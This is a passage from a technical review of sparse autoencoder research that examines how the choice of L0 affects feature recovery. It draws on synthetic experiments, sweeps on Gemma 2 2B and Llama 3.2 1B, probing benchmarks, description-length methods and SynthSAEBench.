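To test the first assumption, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE whose encoder and decoder directions were the true features. They restricted it to several L0 values and compared it with SAEs trained at the same values. On the fifty-feature data at an L0 of 5, the correct SAE had an error of 4.88 and the trained one 2.73, although every latent of the trained SAE was mixed. On the twenty-feature data at an L0 of 4, the error was 0.53 for the correct SAE and 0.42 for the trained one. The gap was largest at very low L0. With one or two active latents on the fifty-feature data,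 the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, but their latents hardly resembled any feature.

The error of 4.88 is about what one would expect. At an L0 of 5, the correct SAE leaves out six of the eleven present features on average, and each omitted feature adds its squared strength to the error. BatchTopK drops the weakest features, whose squared strengths average about 0.8, so the total is roughly 4.8. The paper's stated frequencies for the 50 features add up to 9.9 instead of 11. The stated frequencies are probably slightly too low and 11 is right, because a true L0 of 9.9 would give an error of only about 3.8.

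Most of the trained SAE's advantage comes from its mixed latents, though some comes from the correct SAE's lack of a decoder bias. A bias could reconstruct the average of what the correct SAE leaves out. By a rough calculation that treats the features as independent, this would lower its error to about 4.1, still far above the trained SAE's 2.73.

A training method that always found the true features would therefore look worse than ordinary training at every L0 below the true one. Someone who used the plot to choose between them would reject the better method. The mixed latents preserve more of the activation vector, so they would be the right choice for pure compression, but researchers mostly train SAEs to find out what the network represents.

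The experiment shows that these plots can rank SAEs wrongly, but it does not show that they have done so for any published designs. A design with a lower error may also have better latents, especially if its L0 is close to the true one. But a reader cannot tell this from the plot alone, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most published SAEs for language models have an L0 that is too low.

### When L0 is too high

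In *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give experiments but no proof for the case where L0 is too high. They suggest that the additional latents allow several solutions with perfect reconstruction, so training does not favor the correct one.

Such solutions are easy to construct. Let the second latent be $v_2=f_2$ and give the first a negative component of $f_2$, so that $v_1=f_1-\varepsilon f_2$. The second latent can then cancel this component by firing more strongly:

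$$m_1f_1+m_2f_2=m_1v_1+(m_2+\varepsilon m_1)\,v_2 .$$

The reconstruction is perfect, but the second latent now fires whenever either feature is present. If the features are independent and each is present on 25% of inputs, the true L0 is 0.5, while the mixed latents have an L0 of 0.69. An SAE with an L0 of 0.5 can't reconstruct every input with the mixed latents, so minimizing reconstruction error favors the correct ones. This no longer holds at an L0 of 0.7, which is high enough for the mixed latents to reconstruct every input.

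In this construction, mixing adds one firing whenever $f_1$ is present without $f_2$. If $f_1$ is rare, this adds few firings overall, so even an L0 that is slightly too high leaves room for errors in the latents for rare features. This fits the twenty-feature data, where too high an L0 affected rare features more and too low an L0 affected frequent ones more. The latents also mixed features in no consistent direction when L0 was too high, but all absorbed the same correlated feature when it was too low.

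Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found independently that reconstruction can improve while the latents get worse. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. It represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed vectors and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. The results are averages over three runs:

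| $k$ | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

From the top to the bottom row, the error fell by a factor of 34 while the SAEs lost nearly all the features. SAEs with an L1 penalty showed the same trend. However, eight suitable latents are enough to reconstruct any vector in eight dimensions, so sparsity hardly restricts the solution at $k=9$ and $k=13$. Activation vectors in language models have thousands of dimensions, far more than any practical L0.

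Bal's results also don't show that the best L0 is the true one. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, so an input contains about 1.1 of the 22 features on average, and $k=4$ is well above that. The SAE still recovered all 22, perhaps because it had more than 100 spare latents to absorb the extra activations. Bal reported no results for lower $k$.

Recovery by this measure doesn't guarantee that the latent fires when the feature is present. In one well-trained SAE, the best-matching latents for two of the 22 features never did. Since the measure ignores the sign, a latent that points in the opposite direction to the feature also counts as a match.

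### Changing L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. The SAE recovered the true features when they started L0 too high and lowered it to the true value, but it kept wrong latents when they started L0 too low and raised it to the true value. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a run on the twenty-feature data in which L0 fell slowly from 10 to 2. The latents were partly wrong at first, became perfect at an L0 of 5, and then got worse again.

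The difference probably comes from how the latents go wrong. When L0 is too low, a common feature such as $f_0$ may lose its own latent. Recovering it would require changing what another latent represents, which could increase the error at first. When L0 is too high, many latents are still correct, and the wrong ones depend on unnecessary firings. Lowering L0 limits those firings, which pushes the SAE towards the true features.

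This favours starting with a high L0, as Anthropic's 2025 recipe does. But L0 should not fall below the correct value even briefly, because the damage may be permanent. Starting at the correct solution doesn't help if the final L0 is too low, as the five-feature experiment showed.

Another option is to train at two values of L0 at once. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* computes the reconstruction error of the same SAE with $k_1$ and with $k_2$ active latents and minimises

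$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{k_1}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{k_2}.$$

On the twenty-feature data, with $k_1=4$, $k_2=8$ and $\beta=1$, the SAE had a separate latent for $f_0$ but still mixed some of it into others. With $\beta=20$, it recovered all the features, although training at an L0 of 8 alone had broken most latents. Many solutions have almost the same error at the higher L0, so even a small contribution from the lower one may determine which solution the SAE learns. The higher L0 discourages positive mixing. If the latent for $f_1$ contains some $f_0$, the SAE can't exactly reconstruct an input containing only $f_1$, because no other latent points along $-f_0$ to cancel the extra $f_0$.

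This method requires one value below the true L0 and one above it, but not the exact true L0. The result also depends on $\beta$, and with real activations, nobody could choose $\beta$ by checking whether the latents match the true features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the fifty-feature data with Anthropic's 2025 method, and a wide range of sparsity coefficients led to an L0 close to the correct value of 11. They credit the training method, but the data probably helped too. A feature's strength is zero when it is absent and almost always above 0.5 when it is present. Any threshold between 0 and 0.5 therefore makes the latent fire on the right inputs, so moderate changes in the coefficient don't affect L0. If real features are often weakly active, there is no such gap, and L0 will depend more on the coefficient.

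### The right L0 depends on the width

Besides SAEs with one latent for each feature, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the fifty-feature data. Because all features are about equally strong here, an SAE with too few latents should reduce its error most by learning the most frequent ones. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most frequent features are present at once, and the latents were indeed cleanest at an L0 near 7.6. Even then, they contained parts of the features that had no latent.

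An L0 of 11 is correct for 50 latents but too high for 25. SAEs of different widths are usually compared at the same L0, which may therefore favour one width. The calculation would be harder on a language model, because features differ in strength as well as frequency, and it is less clear which ones a narrow SAE will learn.

An SAE can also have more latents than there are features. In a comment on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, its author reports that the spare latents in such SAEs duplicate others, die, or represent combinations of features, such as red triangles when red and triangles already have their own latents. The author regards width and L0 as separate settings and expects the correct L0 to improve an SAE of any width.

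### Feature hedging and feature absorption

The mixing in narrow SAEs is called feature hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that if a feature has no latent, a latent for a correlated feature takes on part of it in both its encoder and decoder directions. This gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider low-L0 mixing a form of hedging, but it happens because too few latents can fire on each input, so making the SAE wider would not help.

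Feature absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature occurs only together with a more general one. For example, a latent for cities in the United States may fail to fire on New York because a latent for New York fires instead, and its decoder direction includes the general feature. One latent then fires where two otherwise would. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. The zero-error solution to the earlier two-feature example, with latents along $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$, is a case of absorption, so too low an L0 can encourage absorption as well as mixing.

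## Finding the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B

On synthetic data, one can set an SAE's L0 to the average number of features present, but nobody knows this number for a language model. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal it, because the error generally falls as L0 rises, and mixed latents reduce the error when L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked for a sign of mixing in the SAE's weights.

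### Decoder pairwise cosine similarity

Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(v_i,v_j)| .$$

Mixing raises $c_{\text{dec}}$ because latents that contain part of the same feature are no longer perpendicular. Suppose the true features are perpendicular, and each latent combines its own feature $f_i$ with an amount $a_i$ of a common feature $g$:

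$$v_i=\sqrt{1-a_i^2}\,f_i+a_i\,g,\qquad \cos(v_i,v_j)=a_i a_j .$$

$c_{\text{dec}}$ is zero for the correct latents and positive once two latents both contain part of $g$. It uses absolute values so that positive and negative similarities don't cancel. It also rises if a latent contains part of a feature that has its own latent, but not if each latent picks up a different feature that no other latent contains.

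Real dictionaries have more latents than dimensions, so their directions must overlap somewhat. Random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.0166 for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Against this background, $c_{\text{dec}}$ can detect strong and widespread mixing, but not mixing that is mild or confined to a small part of the dictionary. If every latent contained the same feature with $a_i=0.1$, $c_{\text{dec}}$ would rise only to 0.0185. With $a_i=0.2$ it would reach 0.040. If only a tenth of the latents shared the feature, just 1% of pairs would be affected, and even $a_i=0.3$ would raise $c_{\text{dec}}$ by only about 4%.

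Dead latents weaken it further because the published code averages over all pairs of latents in the dictionary, including latents that never fire. If half of the latents are dead and still have roughly random directions, only a quarter of the pairs consist of two live latents. Leaving dead latents out of the average would be better.

On the synthetic data with 50 features, $c_{\text{dec}}$ averaged over five seeds was lowest at the true L0 of 11. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into 40 dimensions so that they overlapped, the minimum was still roughly at 11. For SAEs with 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the correct L0 for that width. The L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stays near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties, and their $c_{\text{dec}}$ was also lowest near that L0.

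This data suits the measure because the true features are perpendicular, or overlap only as much as the limited number of dimensions requires. In a language model, related features may overlap more than that, for example because the model uses them in similar ways. The correct dictionary might then not have the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

### The sweeps and the probing benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso next trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, and used three random seeds for each L0.

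To check $c_{\text{dec}}$ against something outside the SAE, they used the sparse probing benchmark of Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* It consists of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each text, the SAE encodes the language model's activation vector at the last token. The benchmark then selects the $k$ latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes in the training data,

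$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[z_i\mid\text{yes}]-\mathbb{E}[z_i\mid\text{no}]\,\big| ,$$

and fits a logistic regression to these latents alone. Kantamneni and colleagues score the result by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report F1 scores instead, with $k=16$ for the later layers.

On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as on synthetic data. On layer 5 of Gemma, it rose sharply as L0 became low but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum inside the flat range. Both curves had an elbow at an L0 of about 200, below which $c_{\text{dec}}$ jumped. Sparse probing performance also peaked at this L0, where the average latent fires on 0.6% of tokens.

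The agreement with probing is encouraging, but it depends on using the elbow of the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve instead of its minimum. On synthetic data, the rule was to choose the L0 with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$, but on layer 5 of Gemma the elbow fits the probing results better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso identify the elbow by eye, apparently on the same runs whose probing results it is supposed to predict. A stronger test would define the elbow first and then apply that definition to new layers and models.

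Kantamneni and colleagues provide some independent evidence from a larger language model and JumpReLU SAEs that somebody else had trained. They tested all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that a higher L0 led to better probes, whereas width hardly mattered. However, this shows only that the lower values were too low for probing. The SAE with 131,000 latents that they used for their main results apparently had an L0 of 193, so the comparison could not show whether probes get worse when L0 is well above 200.

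A low L0 might also hurt probing without any mixing. At an L0 of 20, an SAE has to describe the last token's activation vector with about 20 latents. If a property of the whole text contributes little to this vector, none of them may represent it. Raising L0 makes room for the property, even if the latents mix features just as much. This could explain why probing improves up to an L0 of 200, but not why it gets worse beyond that. The joint change in probing and $c_{\text{dec}}$ is therefore better evidence of mixing than the improvement in probing alone.

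### BatchTopK against JumpReLU at high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on a billion tokens for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The two types behaved similarly at low L0, with high $c_{\text{dec}}$ and poor probing results. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250–300 for JumpReLU, and the elbow was again roughly at the L0 with the best probing results. At high L0, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK, and JumpReLU SAEs were much better at probing. However, F1 scores across the whole sweep ranged only from about 0.78 to 0.84, so even a badly chosen L0 lowers the score by a few points at most on this test.

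The difference is probably because a trained BatchTopK SAE has one threshold for all latents, while JumpReLU learns one for each. Suppose feature A has strengths between 1 and 3 when present, and its latent has pre-activations of up to 0.5 when A is absent, because other features overlap with it. Suppose feature B has strengths between 5 and 10, and its latent has pre-activations of up to 2 when B is absent. The right threshold is between 0.5 and 1 for A and between 2 and 5 for B, so no single threshold suits both. A threshold of 1.5 makes L0 too low for latent A, which stays off when A is weak, and too high for latent B, which fires on some inputs without B.

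BatchTopK can partly correct this with the encoder biases $c_i$. With a common threshold $t$, a latent fires when

$$e_i\cdot(x-b)>t-c_i ,$$

so a lower bias has the same effect on firing as a higher threshold. But the bias also changes how strongly the latent fires, because it is part of the output. A JumpReLU SAE can set the two separately. This fits a difference between the trained SAEs on layer 12: the encoder biases varied much more between latents in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU ones. The JumpReLU thresholds also varied more as L0 rose, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take as a sign that they adapt to individual latents.

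As further evidence, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected training inputs onto the decoder directions of four BatchTopK SAEs. Almost any input should have a small positive or negative projection onto a direction that contains parts of many features, so more mixing should widen the peak around zero in the distribution of projections. The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but a large second hump of projections appeared above 10. They suspect that some latents had become purer at 750 while others had become more mixed.

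The histogram combines all latents, so it can't show whether two such groups exist. The hump could also come from a small number of dense latents with large activations. Separate histograms for each latent would help settle this. The result at 2,000 is less surprising, because the number of active latents nearly equals the number of dimensions in the activations, so sparsity hardly restricts the solution.

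The JumpReLU SAEs also had a different sparsity loss, a different method for reviving dead latents and a lower learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds. To isolate it, one could train JumpReLU SAEs with a single threshold shared by all latents and see whether their advantage at high L0 disappears.

*ClasSAE* (2026), which introduces another SAE design, independently compares JumpReLU and BatchTopK at an L0 of about 380. JumpReLU explained more of the variance (98.6%, compared with 97.3% for BatchTopK), but fewer of its latents fired on the validation data (58%, compared with 71%). These figures don't show which SAE mixed features less.

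### L0 in released SAEs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also surveyed the L0 of public SAEs listed in both the SAELens library and Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Most had an L0 below 100. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is 200–250, and conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

Other sources agree on which L0 values are common. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes values from 128 to 512 as rarely used in practice. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the "canonical" Gemma Scope SAEs, which many users choose by default, have an L0 close to 100. Kantamneni and colleagues used a Llama Scope SAE with an L0 of 55.

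Newer releases have not moved to higher values. Google DeepMind (2025) published Gemma Scope 2 in December, and Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one of its SAE collections, lists three target ranges and generally recommends the middle one:

| SAEs | Language model | L0 |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama Scope, 128,000 latents | Llama 3.1 8B | 55 |
| Gemma Scope, canonical | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | about 100 |
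| Gemma Scope 2, "small" | Gemma 3 4B | 10–20 |
| Gemma Scope 2, "medium" | Gemma 3 4B | 30–60 |
| Gemma Scope 2, "large" | Gemma 3 4B | 60–150 |

Even the top of the "large" range is below 200. Gemma Scope 2 also includes SAEs with up to a million latents, and the gap could be larger for these because the correct L0 rose with the number of latents on synthetic data. But the estimate of 200–250 comes from one layer of an older, smaller model, and nobody has published a comparable sweep for Gemma 3. The evidence against the canonical Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B is more direct, because some of them were trained on the layers in the sweeps.

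### How far to trust an L0 of 200

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge the flat minima. They consider $c_{\text{dec}}$ more reliable for ruling out a clearly wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than for finding the best one. They advise combining it with tests such as sparse probing. They think $c_{\text{dec}}$ is most useful where no labelled tests exist, for example for models of biology or chemistry.

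The sweeps cover three layers of Gemma 2 2B (5, 12 and 20) and one of Llama 3.2 1B. They do not vary the width, so an L0 of 200 is an estimate for SAEs with about 32,768 latents on small language models. Anyone who trains a much wider SAE would have to repeat the sweep.

Sparse probing is also the only outside check, and Kantamneni and colleagues found several problems with treating it as a measure of correct latents:

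- On a task that separates human from AI-written text, a latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop.
- A majority of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample from a standard data set on grammaticality.
- A latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French.

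A probe with 16 latents can also hide mixing, because if one latent detects $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ and another detects $f_2$, logistic regression can subtract the second from the first. A single-latent probe would test more strictly whether latents are pure. The best SAE in a sweep may also still be poor. When Kantamneni and colleagues added SAE probes to a set of ordinary probes and chose between them by validation score, they selected the SAE probe on 14 of 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

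Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low L0 explains many disappointing steering results, because strengthening a mixed latent pushes the language model towards several features at once, including combinations that never occur in real text. They didn't test this, but steering with SAEs from the same sweep could provide another check on whether an L0 near 200 is best.

The main argument for a lower L0 is that sparser codes are easier to read. Explaining one token at an L0 of 200 means reading four times as many latents as at 50. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's experiments also suggest that dense latents are harder to interpret at high L0. These drawbacks don't show that the sparser latents are correct. People mostly judge a latent by the examples on which it fires most strongly. Its main feature is likely to be present in those examples, so a small component of another feature would be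 hard to notice. Someone who prefers short explanations could also train at a higher L0 and read only the strongest latents on each token.

For an SAE of this size on Gemma 2 2B, the evidence is good enough to distrust an L0 of 20 or 50 and to include values of 200 or more in a sweep, but not to choose between 150 and 300.

### Minimum description length

A different approach treats an SAE as a way to compress activations and prefers the one that needs the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a rough upper bound for the description length of one activation vector:

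$$\text{DL}\lesssim L_0\,(B+\log_2 n).$$

Each active latent takes $B$ bits to encode its strength and $\log_2 n$ bits to identify it among the $n$ latents. An open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has an L0 of 65 and about 25,000 latents. With $B=7$, this gives $65\times(7+14.6)\approx1{,}405$ bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at seven bits each would take 5,376 bits.

At the sparse extreme, an SAE could have one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, identifying the latent takes $128\times15.6\approx1{,}999$ bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give a total of 13,993 bits for this case, which is seven times as many. They seem to have multiplied by $B=7$ where their formula adds it. The correct total is about 2,006 bits, only 43% more than for the real SAE. The comparison also favors the real SAE because it is allowed some error, explaining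 93% of the variance.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using SAEs with different widths and L0 but the same reconstruction error. The sparsest and widest SAEs learned latents that resembled whole digits, and the densest learned small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This result is sensible, but the only evidence that strokes are the right features is that they look plausible.

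Minimizing description length can also prevent an SAE from adding a latent for the combination of two independent features, which sparsity encourages. Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs. With one latent for each, L0 is 0.20. Adding a third latent for inputs with both features, and letting the first two fire only when their feature is alone, lowers L0 to 0.19. But it raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input if each latent's firing is encoded separately. The third latent shortens the description only if the two features occur together often enough.

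Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method cannot choose L0 for a given width, because it compares only SAEs with about the same reconstruction error. At a fixed width, the bound falls with L0. Keeping the error equal doesn't solve mixing either, because mixed latents lower the error at low L0 and so make a sparse SAE look better than it is.

Widening the SAE also adds very little to the bound. With 32,768 latents, each active latent takes $7+15=22$ bits to describe. Halving L0 at the same error shortens the description unless each active latent then takes more than 44 bits, which would require more than $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion, latents. For large dictionaries, the rough bound will therefore nearly always favour a sparser and wider SAE. It leaves out the bits needed to describe the decoder, which Ayonrinde and colleagues neglect because their number doesn't grow with the amount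 of data.

### Matching the length of the activation vector

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, try to infer the number of active latents from the input itself. If an activation vector is a sum of perpendicular features, its squared length equals the sum of their squared strengths. Their top-AFA SAE therefore sorts the latents by strength on each input and keeps the number $k$ for which

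$$\sqrt{z_{(1)}^2+\dots+z_{(k)}^2}$$

comes closest to $\|x-b\|$, where $z_{(1)}$ is the largest activation and the decoder directions have length one. A further loss, $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}(\|z\|-\|x\|)^2$, trains the SAE to make the two lengths agree.

Real features are not exactly perpendicular, so Lee and colleagues derive an error bound. If no two directions have an absolute cosine similarity above $\varepsilon$, then

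$$\frac{\|x\|^2}{1+\varepsilon(n-1)}\le\|z\|^2\le\frac{\|x\|^2}{1-\varepsilon(n-1)} .$$

The upper limit only makes sense if $\varepsilon(n-1)$ is below one. Their SAEs for GPT-2 have 12,288 latents, so $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.00008. Even random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036, so the bound guarantees almost nothing in practice. The approximation may still be good, because the overlaps of unrelated features largely cancel. For random directions, the squared length would typically be off by only about 5%. But features that occur together may be related and overlap in the same direction, which would make the error larger.

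The larger problem is that the length of a vector does not determine how many features it contains. One feature with a strength of 10 gives the same length as 100 perpendicular features with a strength of one. The SAE can therefore satisfy the criterion at very different values of L0, and the weight of the additional loss strongly affects which one it reaches. These are the results for two layers of GPT-2, where "error" is the normalised mean squared error:

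| $\lambda_{\text{AFA}}$ | L0, layer 6 | Error, layer 6 | L0, layer 8 | Error, layer 8 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.0002 | 2,419 | 0.0002 |
| 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.0002 | 2,104 | 0.0002 |
| 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 | 1,973 | 0.0002 |
| 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 | 1,579 | 0.0033 |

Lee and colleagues claim that their method removes the need to tune $k$, but the user has to tune a loss weight instead. On layer 6, L0 ranges from 315 to 2,344 depending on this weight. Lee and colleagues recommend 1/32, a common weight for auxiliary losses, and say it is an open question why other values work less well.

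At the recommended weight, more than 2,000 latents are active on a vector with 768 dimensions, so the almost perfect reconstruction is not evidence that the latents are right. An ordinary TopK SAE reached about the same error on layer 6 with $k=1{,}024$. In the independent run in *ClasSAE*, top-AFA produced an L0 of 1,184, about three times the value at which the other designs were compared. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right that too high an L0 also mixes features, top-AFA's L0 is probably too high, whereas that of most released SAEs is too low.

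### Adjusting L0 during training

A sweep is expensive because it requires a separate SAE for each L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore tried to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$ within a single run. Every 100 steps, their procedure changes L0 by a small amount $\Delta L_0$. At the next evaluation it estimates the slope,

$$g=\frac{c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{new}}-c_{\text{dec}}^{\text{old}}}{\Delta L_0},$$

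using averages over ten training steps to reduce noise. The Adam optimiser then uses this slope to choose the next change in L0. Training starts with L0 too high, because an SAE may not recover once L0 has been too low.

Because $c_{\text{dec}}$ is almost flat above the correct L0, the procedure also needs a slight push downwards. To provide this, the paper's formula subtracts $0.1\,|g|$ from the slope $g$. But an optimiser that minimises $c_{\text{dec}}$ moves against the slope, so the subtraction would push L0 up. The sign is presumably a mistake, and $g+0.1\,|g|$ would push L0 down as intended.

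The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. $c_{\text{dec}}$ responds to a new L0 only after many steps, so the estimated slope partly reflects earlier changes to L0, and L0 can easily overshoot. The result depends on the starting L0, the learning rate and the limits on each change. It would be hard to know whether these settings were right without running the sweep that the procedure is meant to replace.

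*SynthSAEBench* also adjusts sparsity during training. Its controller changes the sparsity coefficient of L1 and JumpReLU SAEs until they reach a target L0 that the user has chosen. This makes it easier to sweep over L0 values but doesn't help to choose the target.

L0 can also be chosen after training. HierarchicalTopK, the method in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trains one SAE to reconstruct well at many values of L0. An SAE trained for values up to 128 reconstructed at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for 32, 64 and 128. But this test measured only reconstruction, and all its values are below the 200 suggested by the sweeps on Gemma and Llama. Judging by the synthetic runs with two values of L0, HierarchicalTopK might learn better latents if it were trained for values up to several hundred, with more weight on the higher ones.

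## SynthSAEBench: dead latents, L0 and feature recovery measured together

The fifty-feature data have no hierarchy, and an SAE can give every feature its own latent. Neither is likely to be true for a language model. In February 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with much larger and less tidy synthetic data. *SynthSAEBench* reports dead latents and feature recovery for the same SAEs at several values of L0, so readers can check whether the two are connected.

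### How the data are built

The standard data set has 16,384 features, each with a direction $f_i$ in 768 dimensions. An input is a constant vector plus the features present, each multiplied by its strength $m_i$:

$$x=b_0+\sum_i m_i f_i .$$

To decide which features are present, the generator draws a normally distributed number $g_i$ for each feature. Feature $i$ is present if

$$g_i>\Phi^{-1}(1-p_i),$$

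which happens with probability $p_i$. The numbers are correlated, so some features tend to occur together and others tend not to.

The frequencies $p_i$ follow a power law from 40% down to 0.05%, so most features are rare. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees with four levels, where each feature above the lowest level has four children. A child can be present only if its parent is, and no two siblings can be present together. With 21 features per dimension, the directions have to overlap, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The true L0 is 34.

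Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than there are features. At that width, three quarters of the features can't have their own latent, so the best L0 should be below the true L0, as it was for the narrow SAEs on the fifty-feature data. They chose an L0 of 25 for their follow-up experiments because it seemed to suit most SAE types.

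### Scoring directions and firings separately

The first score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), concerns only the decoder directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature $f_{i(j)}$ so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and takes the average:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|\cos(v_j,f_{i(j)})| .$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and random directions would score roughly 0.15.

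The second score measures how well latents fire when their features are present. The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its decoder direction. The F1 score again combines precision (the share of the latent's firings on which that feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires). The benchmark averages F1 over latents without weighting them by frequency, so the many latents for rare features dominate the average.

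High precision is hard to achieve for rare features. Suppose a feature is present on 0.5% of inputs and its latent detects 90% of these cases. The latent's precision is 82% if it also fires by mistake on 0.1% of inputs, and falls to 47% if it does so on 0.5%.

### What changes with L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. Besides L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, they included Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE, the type used in Gemma Scope 2, must here reconstruct the input from its first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents alone as well as from all 4,096. With $\hat x_w$ for the reconstruction from the first $w$ latents, its reconstruction loss is

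$$\sum_{w}\|x-\hat x_w\|^2 .$$

This discourages absorption. If a latent for dogs is among the first 128, it has to fire on poodles too, because those 128 latents have to reconstruct inputs with poodles even when the later latents aren't used.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, despite poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for logistic regression trained on the activations with the correct labels. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect the features, but the SAEs don't fully extract it.

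A higher L0 increased recall and reduced precision. Some loss of precision is unavoidable at the top of the range, where L0 is 45. If every latent tracks a different feature, at most 34 of the 45 active latents can be right on average, and fewer if many of the features present have no latent.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 35 SAEs on the same data and found that F1 and MCC were highest at different values of L0. F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45 for every SAE type except Matryoshka, whose F1 peaked at about 25–30. MCC rose gently with L0 or levelled off. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across the SAEs, so even the best directions were far from exact.

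A further test went well above the true L0. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran four SAE types on the benchmark with its own training settings. It measured recovery by the average highest cosine similarity between true and learned directions, without one-to-one pairing:

| SAE type | Variance explained, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
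| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.840 | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Every SAE type recovered the feature directions better at an L0 of 100, about three times the true value, but on the fifty-feature data, latents went wrong both above and below the true L0. The larger benchmark supports the warning that a low L0 harms the directions, but gives little evidence that a high L0 does. A high L0 mainly makes latents fire when they shouldn't.

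The table also ranks Matryoshka last, although it came first in the original comparison. This change may be due to the different training settings and recovery measure, but it makes the ranking of SAE types less certain than the effect of L0.

JumpReLU did slightly worse than BatchTopK at high L0, although it had done much better on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't explain this. One possible reason is that the average strength of every feature in the benchmark lies between 4 and 5, so a single threshold suits most latents and JumpReLU gains little from setting one for each latent.

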